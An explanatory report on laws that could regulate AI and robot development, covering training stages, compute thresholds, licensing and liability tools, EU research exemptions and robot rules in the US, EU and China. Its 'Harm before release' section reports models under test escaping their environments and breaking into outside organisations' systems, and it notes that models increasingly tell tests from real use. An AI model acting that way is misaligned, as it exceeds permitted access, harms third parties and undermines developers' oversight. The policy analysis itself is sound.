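# Laws restricting the development of advanced robots and AI: what they could require

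## What a law on development would regulate

Laws on artificial intelligence and robots fall into two broad kinds. The more familiar kind regulates how people sell and use finished systems, for example where a delivery robot may drive or what a bank must explain when its software turns down a loan. The other kind, laws on development, regulates how companies and laboratories research, train and build those systems. These laws are newer and more disputed. The mildest only require developers to report what they are doing, while bills from 2026 would ban some kinds of development.

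Development covers all the work of creating a system before others can use it: research, design, training, testing, and use inside the developer's own organisation. Deployment starts when the developer makes the system available to customers or the public, or begins using it in the outside world. The stages of development overlap, and a law could regulate something different at each one.

### From research to use by others

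The earliest stage is research, in which a team proposes a new design or training method and tests it on small models, often at modest cost. Nothing exists yet that anyone could buy or inspect, and the equipment is fairly ordinary, so a law that applies here has to name an activity or an aim. The European Union's AI Act largely does not regulate this stage. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity that takes place before a system or model goes on the market or into service.

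The next step is the training run, the computation that adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to fit a body of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a first phase called pre-training, in which developers feed the model enormous quantities of text, images or audio. It lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This is probably the easiest step for an outsider to notice. Some developers rent the chips from specialised providers, so a law can put duties on those providers as well as on the developers. Developers already filter the training data, and a legislature could require them to leave out, say, detailed material on making weapons.

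Post-training is much harder to see from outside. Developers refine the model on smaller, chosen datasets, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. This takes less computation than pre-training but a lot of human labour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation during use, and less from larger initial training runs. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. In one case the fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting pre-training. A law that covered only enormous training runs would miss a growing share of what makes systems capable.

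Developers alternate between training and testing a model until it meets their specification, so a duty to test can apply several times before release. A law can prescribe the tests, require developers to hand over the results, or have someone else run the tests. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that performance in such tests does not reliably predict risk in real use, and that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

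The developer often starts using the system for its own work before testing has finished. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment and distinguish it from both building and release. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. The risks can be higher than after release, because employees may use versions that comply with any request, and a company may let the system access its code and launch new training runs, so that it helps build its successor. Customers and outside researchers can't see how the system is used during this period.

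Laws cover internal use unevenly. According to Kwon and Casper's January 2026 comparison, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover it expressly but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, had no means of enforcement until a system left the company. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal use, because the Act covers systems that a provider puts into service for its own use but exempts some research.

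Release is a definite event that a law can use to trigger duties. The developer may keep the model on its own servers and sell access, or publish the parameters for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall the model. The last stage is use by others, where the developer's duties can continue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the AI Act's requirement that providers keep monitoring high-risk systems after deployment. Laws on use mostly cover this stage, but developers keep fine-tuning released systems, so some development continues after release.

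### How a robot differs from a model

An AI model is software, while a robot's abilities come from its body, from the control software that moves its joints and keeps it upright, and increasingly from a trained general-purpose model that works out what to do. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement for humanoids as three layers. At the top, a model trained on images and text interprets the scene and the instruction. Below it, a vision-language-action model produces movement commands, and at the bottom a controller executes the coordinated motion. Engineers make a vision-language-action model by further training a pretrained vision-language model to output robot actions, as *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) explains.

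A robot's body has physical limits that no AI model can remove. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes two trade-offs. A bigger battery makes the robot heavier, which drains the battery faster, and a machine strong enough for hard physical labour is a hazard to the people beside it. A lack of data also limits development. Robots learn quickly in simulation but may then fall over at an unexpected kerb, so firms collect data by paying people to wear sensors at work or by filling halls with remote-controlled robots practising chores. Robot bodies are getting cheaper. The average cost of a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan.

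General-purpose models can now do part of the work, sooner than many expected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends in December 2025, listed household work among the tasks most experts agreed such systems could not do. By the autumn of 2026, that statement needed qualifying. Huh and colleagues dropped the middle layer and had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, direct a Unitree humanoid through a library of ready-made skills such as picking up objects and opening drawers. In their demonstration, the robot tidied an unfamiliar kitchen without any training specific to that room.

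AI-controlled robots are still unreliable. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 40% of trials when given direct control of real robot hardware with no task-specific training. It managed basic picking and placing, failed some more constrained tasks entirely, and was slow. Figure, a Californian robot maker that trains its own specialised models, has a self-reported success rate of 56% for household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). The 9% it reports for a model trained without its dataset of human behaviour is perhaps more informative.

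This makes "robot development" awkward to regulate. OpenAI did not design Astra for the physical world, so a law aimed at robot makers would not cover it. A company that runs a strong robot on a small model could likewise fall outside a law aimed at very large models.

### An invented household humanoid

Suppose a company wants to sell a humanoid robot that does housework. It buys the bodies from a manufacturer and trains its own 7-billion-parameter control model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens. A token is a small unit of data, such as a piece of a word, a patch of an image, or a coded fragment of movement. The company and its figures are invented.

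Engineers estimate the compute of a training run with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. (Operations *per second*, which often go by almost the same abbreviation, measure the speed of a chip.) The 6 comes from how training works. For each token the model first computes an output, at about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about four more: two to carry the error signal back through the layers and two to work out the adjustments. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a practical guide to compute accounting, gives this breakdown. It adds that the rule leaves out the calculations by which a model relates tokens to one another,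 a small correction unless the sequences are very long. For the invented company the sum is:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The rule matches a worked example in the European Commission's guidelines, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The example gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which is six times the product of those two numbers. Another example puts 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, the household model would need roughly 240,000 chip-hours, or ten days on a thousand chips.

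This is a small run by the standards of the largest developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that a model first passed 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 200 times as much, in February 2025. Some statutes use compute thresholds to decide which models they cover, and the household model would be far below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes "systemic risk". The rule counts only the run itself. If the company had started from another firm's pretrained model, as makers of vision-language-action models usually do, its own run might have used only a small fraction of the total compute, and the other firm would have used the rest.

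### The legal tools

Eight tools recur in statutes and proposals. The last column applies each to the invented company.

| Tool | What the law does | For the household humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids an activity, with no planned end | The company may not train the model |
| Moratorium | Halts an activity until a date, or until a stated condition holds | It waits until a regulator has issued safety rules |
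| Licence | Forbids an activity unless an authority approves it first | It applies before the training run and starts only with approval |
| Notification | Obliges the developer to tell an authority, without needing its consent | It reports the run and carries on |
| Disclosure | Obliges the developer to publish or hand over information | It files its safety plan and test results |
| Audit | Lets an independent party check the developer's claims | An outside engineer reads the training logs and tries the prototype |
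| Liability | Makes the developer answer for harm afterwards | It pays if a prototype injures someone |
| Control of inputs | Tracks or restricts what development needs, such as chips | Its cloud provider records who rented the thousand chips, and why |

An important difference between licensing, notification and liability is when, if ever, the authority must decide on a project. A licensing authority must decide before the run, and the developer loses money while it waits. Notification requires no decision. The EU uses notification for models that reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider has two weeks to tell the Commission's AI Office (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Liability postpones the decision until someone has been hurt. This spares harmless projects any paperwork, but it works only if a court can trace the harm to the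 developer and the developer can pay for it, which is plausible for a minor injury such as a broken wrist but much less so for a catastrophe.

Disclosure rules require developers to report risks, and audits check those reports independently. SB 53 makes developers file regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in it for independent verification, so the regulator has to rely on the company's account. They contrast this with older fields such as nuclear power and drug development. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing. Regulators in both fields can examine the work while its dangers are still poorly understood.

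Controlling inputs is attractive in practice because a chip supplier may be easier to find than a research team. But the supplier knows how much computing a customer buys and may know little about what it is for. Partly for that reason, drafters tend to combine tools. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for the UK by the campaign group ControlAI, backs its ban with a register of compute customers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed in the US by Sanders and Casar, combines a permanent ban with a pause that lasts until a new agency has rules and a process for reviewing models.

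### Judging what does not yet exist

Under a law on development, regulators would have to judge a training run by what it might produce, because before it starts the company has only a plan, a dataset and a compute budget. They could not run the tests an inspector can run on a finished humanoid, such as measuring how hard it grips or checking that it stops when a child steps in front of it. Even the developers may not know what the run will produce, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

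Product law offers little help in regulating development because, as Kwon and Casper point out, it assumes that products are built before they are sold, that danger comes from external use, and that duties begin when a product enters the market. A law on development cannot rely on these assumptions. Earlier intervention can in principle prevent more harm, but it also makes it harder to show whether a particular project would have caused any.

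## The case for regulating uses and leaving research free

If nobody can tell in advance whether a training run will produce something dangerous, one response is to leave training unregulated. On this view, the law should apply only when someone sells a system or puts it to use, for example by connecting it to a bank's accounts or putting it in a house with children. Developers would not need permits for research, training or private testing, and would not have to report them. The EU's AI Act partly follows this approach.

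### Why regulate the use?

The argument starts from the claim that few AI capabilities are harmful in themselves. The control model that lets a humanoid robot lift a saucepan could also let it help a patient out of bed or pin someone to the floor. The computation is much the same in each case, but who gave the instruction, why they gave it and who was in the room differ. A law that kept the model from existing would prevent both the assault and the help for the patient, while a law on uses can punish only the assault.

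The EU adopted a rule of this kind in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans selling, putting into service or using AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to its explanatory recitals, providers may still develop the technical ability to generate and alter images. A provider breaks the rule if its system is meant to make the banned images, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against them. A user breaks it only by setting out to make them. Virtual fitting rooms and anatomical simulations for doctors, which may rely on similar techniques, can stay legal.

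This works because lawmakers could describe the forbidden result fairly precisely, and because the harm they wanted to prevent begins when somebody makes a picture. Other dangers from AI may not have both features.

Supporters of free research can also argue that nobody can foresee where research will lead. Pistillo mentions a model that Google DeepMind built with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies. It was built to understand how brain, body and environment produce an animal's behaviour. Nobody knows whether any of this work will one day help a robot to walk, and an official reading the proposal could only have guessed. Officials who refuse projects on such guesses will stop some useful work, and nobody will learn what it would have produced.

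However, the same ignorance means that researchers can't promise their results will be harmless. Uncertainty favours leaving research free only if wrongly refusing a project does more harm than wrongly allowing it, or if people can correct a wrong approval later. The maker of a clumsy kitchen robot can usually recall it, but a developer can't recall a model whose parameters anyone can download. Much of the disagreement about development laws is about which of these cases advanced AI will resemble.

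Finally, most of the harms people fear from AI are already crimes or give the victim a claim for compensation. Defrauding someone by letter is a crime whether a person or a model wrote the letter. A manufacturer whose robot breaks a customer's wrist can be sued over a defective product, and an employer whose prototype crushes a technician's hand is answerable under workplace safety law. Courts can hear these cases without deciding what intelligence is or how much computation is too much. If that is right, a legislature needs a new law only where it finds a gap, as the EU did with sexual images.

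### What restriction would cost

Published opposition to the Sanders and Casar bill has relied more on the benefits that would be lost than on the argument for regulating uses instead of research. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. He considers these benefits "already tangible", while many of the most dire risks "remain speculative". He also warned that China would not stop, which is an objection to one country acting alone.

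ITIF supports safety research, testing and security work alongside the development of more capable systems, and wants Congress to strengthen the federal effort. Its statement is short and does not quantify the benefits that would be lost under a ban.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins, is probably the best-known example of what AI can do for medicine, and it won its developers a Nobel Prize. But it is a specialised tool, and Pistillo uses it as his example of a model that is *not* general-purpose. The summary by Sanders and Casar defines superintelligence mainly as matching or exceeding people across a broad range of tasks, which AlphaFold does not do. The medical benefits lost to their ban would therefore depend on how much future medicine will come from general systems. Pistillo cites early experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-5 sped up scientific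 work, which suggests that some benefits would be lost, but ITIF has not shown how large they are.

The bill's pause and its permanent ban would also do different kinds of harm. A pause could delay a treatment, which may be as bad as losing it for someone who is dying now, but later patients would still benefit. A permanent ban would give up any benefits that only a superintelligent system could provide.

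ITIF's contrast between tangible benefits and speculative risks is not quite fair, because it compares what present systems do well with what future systems might do badly. The cures that future systems might find are speculative too. The contrast would be much stronger if the bill also took away present systems, and some critics think it would. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the American libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill would punish developers now for what later systems might do. It adds that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban.

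President Trump has opposed restraint more bluntly, telling the UN General Assembly in September 2026, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. "It" referred to superintelligence, but he announced in the same speech that government documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so he probably meant AI in general. He gave growth as his reason, saying that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that he would not stifle it.

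This puts Trump at odds with some of the people he would be regulating. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the technology leaders on the other side of the argument about government oversight. However, Trump did sign an order in June 2026 creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before public release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports.

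### The EU's two research exemptions

Two clauses of the AI Act protect research. Article 2(6) exempts certain systems and models based on their purpose, and Article 2(8) exempts certain work based on when it happens. The 2026 amendments left both clauses unchanged.

Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A laboratory can use such a system every day and still fall outside the Act. Pistillo reads the word "sole" strictly, so a model that also answers customers' questions would not qualify. One of the Act's recitals keeps other AI systems within the Act even when people use them for research, and distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research.

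The Act defines neither kind of research. To separate them, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which draws a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research happens in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, whereas product-oriented research can take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. He takes two tests from this, scale and purpose. Researchers would be doing scientific research if they trained a deliberately flawed model to study how it fails, or examined a network's parts to see how it computes its answers. A team looking for ways to run its training chips more efficiently would be doing product-oriented research.

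Pistillo also gives reasons to doubt both tests. Size is a weak test because some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, is done on an enormous scale. Purpose is also hard to apply, because a discovery made out of curiosity may end up in the next commercial model. If an AI system devised a new way for models to learn and its owner then adopted the method, it would be hard to say whether the original work was science or product development.

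Article 2(8) exempts work done before a system goes on the market or into service. It is broader in one respect, because it also protects commercial work. Pistillo considers it unclear whether the exemption includes all the planning, pre-training and post-training before a release, or only some of it. Makers of the largest general-purpose models have separate duties that begin during development.

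The exemption has two relevant limits. First, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the work must comply with other applicable EU law, so a developer cannot use Article 2(8) to avoid the rules on personal data, for example. Second, according to the wording in the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) database of AI laws, the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A company that tests its robot in a mock kitchen is exempt, but it loses the exemption when it tests the same robot in a family's kitchen, even if nobody has bought anything.

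Before the European Union's 2026 regulation, the Act's procedure for real-world testing covered only a list of sensitive uses. The regulation extended it to high-risk AI in many regulated products. For some other products, now including machinery, it let each member state decide whether to allow tests. A state that allows them must require the developer to agree a testing plan with the authority, and must ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Having to agree a plan is close to needing a licence, so even a law that mostly leaves research free may require official agreement before a test that involves the public.

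It is harder to judge how well the exemptions work in practice. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, reports that stakeholders have asked for them to be clarified in more detail, particularly for pre-clinical research and the development of medical products. Medicine has long experience of separating research from products, so software developers are unlikely to find the distinction easier to make.

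### Harm before release

The main objection to regulating only uses is that a system can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. In 2026 three large developers reported that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers.

The best-documented case began on 16 July, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. Such agents are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

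OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, reports that the models involved were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations. They got onto the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. No customer had given a bad instruction, and there was no product to recall. OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also accessed four other publicly available services.

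OpenAI (2026) reported in July that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were helping to establish what the models had done, and that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, would assess the models' behaviour. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

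MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes the other two cases more briefly. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from third-party test environments and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test. Sanders' office cites the incidents at all three developers as reasons for the bill.

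These incidents disprove the claim that AI can do no harm before release. They don't show how often such harm occurs, because the accounts don't include the number of tests that ended without trouble. The harm, unauthorised access to a company's computers, was serious, but far less so than the disempowerment of humanity that the bill is meant to prevent.

### Could existing law deal with these incidents?

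Opponents of restricting research can reply that these were security failures. Breaking into computers is already a crime, and a company that runs a dangerous test carelessly may already have to pay for the damage. On this view, developers need better-isolated test environments, and the possibility of paying damages gives them a reason to build them, so the law doesn't need to restrict the research.

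Criminal law looks like a poor fit. The central offence in the main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A court can't try a model, so prosecutors would have to show that some person intended the access, and the published accounts suggest that nobody at OpenAI did. OpenAI described its models as acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", as Fortune (2026) reports, and a Hugging Face employee who helped to write its technical review said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said publicly that his company strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, although malice is not the legal test.

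Negligence is more promising, because the claimant does not have to prove intent. The claimant has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of damage that the law compensates. The warning signs that OpenAI missed would be strong evidence of carelessness. The damage might be a bigger obstacle, since courts are often reluctant to compensate financial loss when nobody was hurt and nothing was physically broken.

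A negligence claim also needs a defendant. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack, and it found out when OpenAI publicly came forward. A less candid developer might have kept quiet. A victim that works with the developer afterwards, as Hugging Face did, may never sue, and then no court decides what counts as a careful test.

More fundamentally, the reply conflicts with OpenAI's own conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security, as reported by CyberScoop. Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, in ways they would accept. Better isolation might have kept the models away from Hugging Face, but it would not have changed what they tried to do. That behaviour developed inside the company's research environment, at a stage that a law on uses would not cover.

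The incidents give most support to modest rules, such as a duty to isolate dangerous tests and report what goes wrong in them, rather than a ban on the research. A supporter of free research could accept such rules by treating any test that might affect outsiders as a use. The EU's rule on real-world testing already does this in part, but it probably doesn't cover these cases. The Act defines such a test as one that takes place outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and OpenAI meant its evaluation to stay inside one.

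The evidence supports the critics' view that harm can occur before release, but it is more mixed on whether existing law is adequate. Negligence law could probably deal with a break-in of this size if the developer can be identified and the victim sues. It would be little help against the much larger harms that worry Sanders and Casar, and the 2026 incidents don't establish how likely those harms are.

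### What the household humanoid's maker would have to do

Under this approach, the invented company can train its 7-billion-parameter control model without telling anyone. It can choose its own data and designs, and let prototypes drop plates in its own test hall. Ordinary law still applies, so the company must protect its technicians from moving machinery, handle recordings of people's homes lawfully, and keep its test systems from damaging other people's systems.

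The company takes on more duties when the robot leaves the hall. If the robot counts as high-risk machinery, the company can try prototypes with families in the EU only in a member state that allows such tests, and it must agree a testing plan with the authority there. The families must give informed consent. Once the company sells the robot, it must follow product rules for machines and answer for injuries.

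This approach suits the company rather well, because an accident with a household robot is the kind of harm that liability handles best. But if the company bought a general-purpose model from another developer to plan the robot's chores, it would depend on tests the supplier ran before release, and the supplier would have no duty to show it the results.

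## Existing and proposed rules on robots as machines

Several governments have written rules specifically for capable robots, many of them in 2026. Most apply to the finished machine and cover who may buy it, which features it needs, or whether it may carry a weapon. Only a few apply to the research and training behind it, and the most detailed of those come from China, where the state is also promoting the industry.

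### Restrictions on buying and selling

The broadest American rule comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to authorise most devices that use radio before anyone can sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-made advanced robots to its "Covered List" of equipment that it refuses to authorise on national security grounds. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 30)* (2026) describes the category as mobile robots over 2 kilograms that use sensors, wireless connections and AI software to move and navigate by themselves. The category includes humanoids and four-legged robots, according to CAICT's *United States* (2026).

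The rule restricts new models much more than old ones. In *准入式贸易管控*, a law-firm analysis, 蒋, 熊 and 叶 (2026) explain that a new foreign model can reach the American market only if the Department of War grants it conditional approval. Models that the FCC authorised before the ban remain legal to import, sell and use, and their makers can continue issuing some software updates until at least 1 January 2029.

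This trade rule also affects development. American software firms rely heavily on Chinese-made robots to develop their own AI, according to Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026). They can keep using the older bodies but may not be able to get better ones that Chinese makers release later. The invented company buys its bodies from a manufacturer, so the rule's effect on it would depend mainly on where that manufacturer's factory is. If it chose a new foreign body, it could still train its control model, but it would need the department's approval to sell the finished humanoid to American households, however safe the control model was.

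The American Security Robotics Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer announced in March 2026, would forbid the federal government to buy or operate ground robots made by adversaries such as China, and would bar federal spending connected with them. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax (2026), the sponsors say such robots could collect data for China or be controlled from there. The military and law enforcement agencies could still do research on Chinese robots, provided the machines cannot exchange data with China.

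That exemption covers agencies that want to find out what a Chinese robot can do. It may not cover a university laboratory that buys a Chinese robot with a federal grant, so the spending ban might affect more research than its sponsors intend. The invented company could ignore the bill unless it took federal money or wanted federal customers.

### Requirements for the finished machine

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory national standard on the ethics of humanoid robot design. Global Times (2026) reports that a humanoid would have to identify itself as a robot for as long as it is switched on, and get the user's explicit confirmation before any intimate physical contact. The standard would forbid it to encourage emotional dependence and would require a way for the user to turn off its emotional mode with one touch. Each robot would carry a unique, tamper-proof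 identifier. Makers would have to encrypt stored biometric data, delete data within set periods, and make it possible to permanently erase all data when the owner scraps the machine.

The standard is at an early stage, so its details may change. IT之家's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* reports that the public could comment from 3 to 9 December on the ministry's plans to draft it and eight other mandatory standards, including ones on electrical and mechanical safety. Robot makers have some influence over the details, since Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech took part in the drafting, according to 聯合新聞網's *怕人類愛上機器人？*, which relays a CNN report.

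The proposal assigns responsibilities to developers as well as manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers. But nearly all the duties the ministry has made public concern either a feature of the machine or how its data is handled. An inspector could check most of them on a robot taken from a warehouse, without knowing how it was trained.

Some of these features would still change how the invented company develops its humanoid. The company can easily build the identifier into the hardware, and it would help investigators trace a robot after an accident. The emotional off-switch is harder to build, because if the robot's manner comes from one large trained model, there may be no separate emotional component to disconnect. The company would have to train the model to behave in two distinct ways, then test that it stays in its unemotional mode when a lonely customer pleads with it.

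In February 2026 a committee under the same ministry published a plan for more standards, which TechNode's *China releases first national standard framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026) describes as the country's first national framework for the field. One of the plan's six parts covers data and the training and deployment of models, according to 环球网's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026). China may therefore eventually have technical standards for training robot models, but a plan to write standards imposes no duties by itself.

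None of this looks like an attempt to slow the industry down. The ministry's 2023 policy on humanoids, *人形机器人创新发展指导意见* (中国政府网), called for mass production by 2025 and world-leading overall strength by 2027. Global Times reports that Chinese manufacturers made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and that an official said in October he expected over 100,000 for the year.

The European Union regulates robots mainly through product safety law. Its Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027, replacing an older directive. It expressly covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which can change what they do as they learn. The manufacturer must assess the hazards that it can foresee, at the time of sale, from the way it intends the machine to evolve. The control system must not let the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people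 must be able to correct the machine at any time. If machine learning of this kind performs a safety function, such as stopping an arm when a person comes too close, an independent body must assess the product before sale.

These requirements suit a factory robot better than a household humanoid. A welding arm has a defined task and a fenced space, whereas a humanoid is meant to go anywhere in the house and do whatever its owner asks. The invented company would have to write down limits that allow housework but still meaningfully restrict what the robot does. It would first have to find out whether the regulation applies, because the regulation excludes many electrical household appliances that other EU safety laws cover, and someone will have to decide whether a household humanoid counts as one.

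The regulation places its duties on the manufacturer that sells the machine or puts it into service, so a laboratory can build a self-evolving robot, study it and dismantle it without having to assess it as a product.

### Bans on armed robots

A Massachusetts bill, the Responsible Robotics Act (H.5444), would ban the manufacture, sale and use of robots equipped with weapons. It would also ban using a robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain anyone. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, offenders would face criminal penalties, and their victims could sue for damages or ask a court to stop the conduct.

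Because the bill bans manufacture, an engineer could break it by mounting a gun on a robot dog in a private workshop, even without a customer. The bill therefore restricts development, though very narrowly. It does not cover the software that would let the robot aim, unless someone attaches a weapon. The state's attorney general could waive the rules for research and education, so a university that wanted to study defences against armed robots would first need a waiver, which would work much like a licence. The bill exempts federal defence work, including work by contractors, and would let police use robots for bomb disposal and when someone is in imminent danger.

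The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1, and in June 2026 it was before the Senate's Ways and Means Committee. It is unclear whether it got any further before the formal session ended on 31 July. Mondaq suggested that legislators might include it in a larger economic development bill. The Senate's version of that larger bill would authorise $25 million for robotics research and development, according to EIN Presswire's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*.

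The industry has mostly welcomed this kind of ban. Boston Dynamics, Unitree and other makers pledged in 2022 not to weaponise their robots, and Boston Dynamics testified for the Senate's companion bill in July 2025. A ban does these companies little harm and protects them from competitors who might frighten the public. The police have more to lose. Governor Newsom of California vetoed a similar bill in 2024 because he thought it would limit useful police work with robots, though both chambers had approved it unanimously.

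The hypothetical company does not plan to arm its humanoid, so the clause on restraint would be the main one relevant to it. A robot that holds a confused grandfather back from the stairs is physically restraining him, and the company would want the law to distinguish this from assault.

### Rules that apply to research

The ethical guidelines that China's Ministry of Science and Technology published on 30 November 2026 are the clearest example of a text about robot research itself. They cover "intelligent robots" of any shape, which IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* roughly defines as robots that sense their surroundings, make decisions and carry out tasks flexibly in changing environments. Developers are to match how strictly humans supervise a robot to how autonomous it is.

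Much of the content resembles the proposed humanoid standard. Robots should be recognisable as robots, and people should always be able to pause or stop them. But some provisions concern the development process:

- Developers who run studies with people must obtain informed consent and let participants withdraw.
- Developers who use synthetic data must label it, disclose how they generated it, and not pass it off as real.
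- Teams working on robots that keep learning must set up a dedicated system of human supervision, and decide in advance which steps need a person's confirmation.
- After a major technical update, a gain in autonomy or a change of use, the team must assess the risks again and, if necessary, repeat the ethics review.

Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation* reports that developers of companion robots must not make longer use or stronger emotional attachment an optimisation objective. In reinforcement learning, the objective is the score that training tries to increase, so the rule restricts how a model is trained. An official could check compliance only by reading the training code, and might still miss a harmless-looking score, such as customer satisfaction, that rises when customers grow attached.

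The robot guidelines may not be binding, though they often use the word "must". An AI ethics subcommittee of a national committee wrote them. Two years earlier, the same subcommittee produced guidelines on brain–computer interfaces and offered them to researchers for reference, as 刘 (2024) reported in *《脑机接口研究伦理指引》发布*.

China's general rules on research ethics are firmer. The science ministry's trial measures on ethics review, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), require a review of any research or technical development that tests or observes people or uses their personal data. They also require a review of work that doesn't directly involve people but could raise ethical risks to life and health or to public order. Companies are responsible for their own reviews, and an organisation working on AI needs an ethics committee if its research covers sensitive areas.

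If the invented company were Chinese, these measures would probably affect it long before it had a product. If it paid fifty people to wear sensors while they cooked and cleaned, it would need an ethics review before collecting the data. Training only in simulated kitchens would raise fewer questions. Under the guidelines, the company would also reassess the risks when a new version of the control model could use a gas stove, even if the robot's body had not changed.

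The European Parliament considered something similar much earlier, in a non-binding resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics. The resolution proposed a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences in which designers and users would accept certain duties. When the EU later legislated on AI, it exempted much research instead, as described above.

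### Export licences for legged robots

China's export controls contain the most precise definitions of any of these texts. From 29 December 2026, exporters need a licence from the commerce ministry to send certain legged robots abroad. A robot with any one of the properties in the table requires a licence, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots, related software, technologies* (2026).

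| Property | Robots that walk on feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with batteries, at rated load | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
| Weight without batteries | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Works stably in heat or cold | At 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | At 55°C or above, or −30°C or below |
| Communication | Radio or satellite | Radio or satellite |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
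| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
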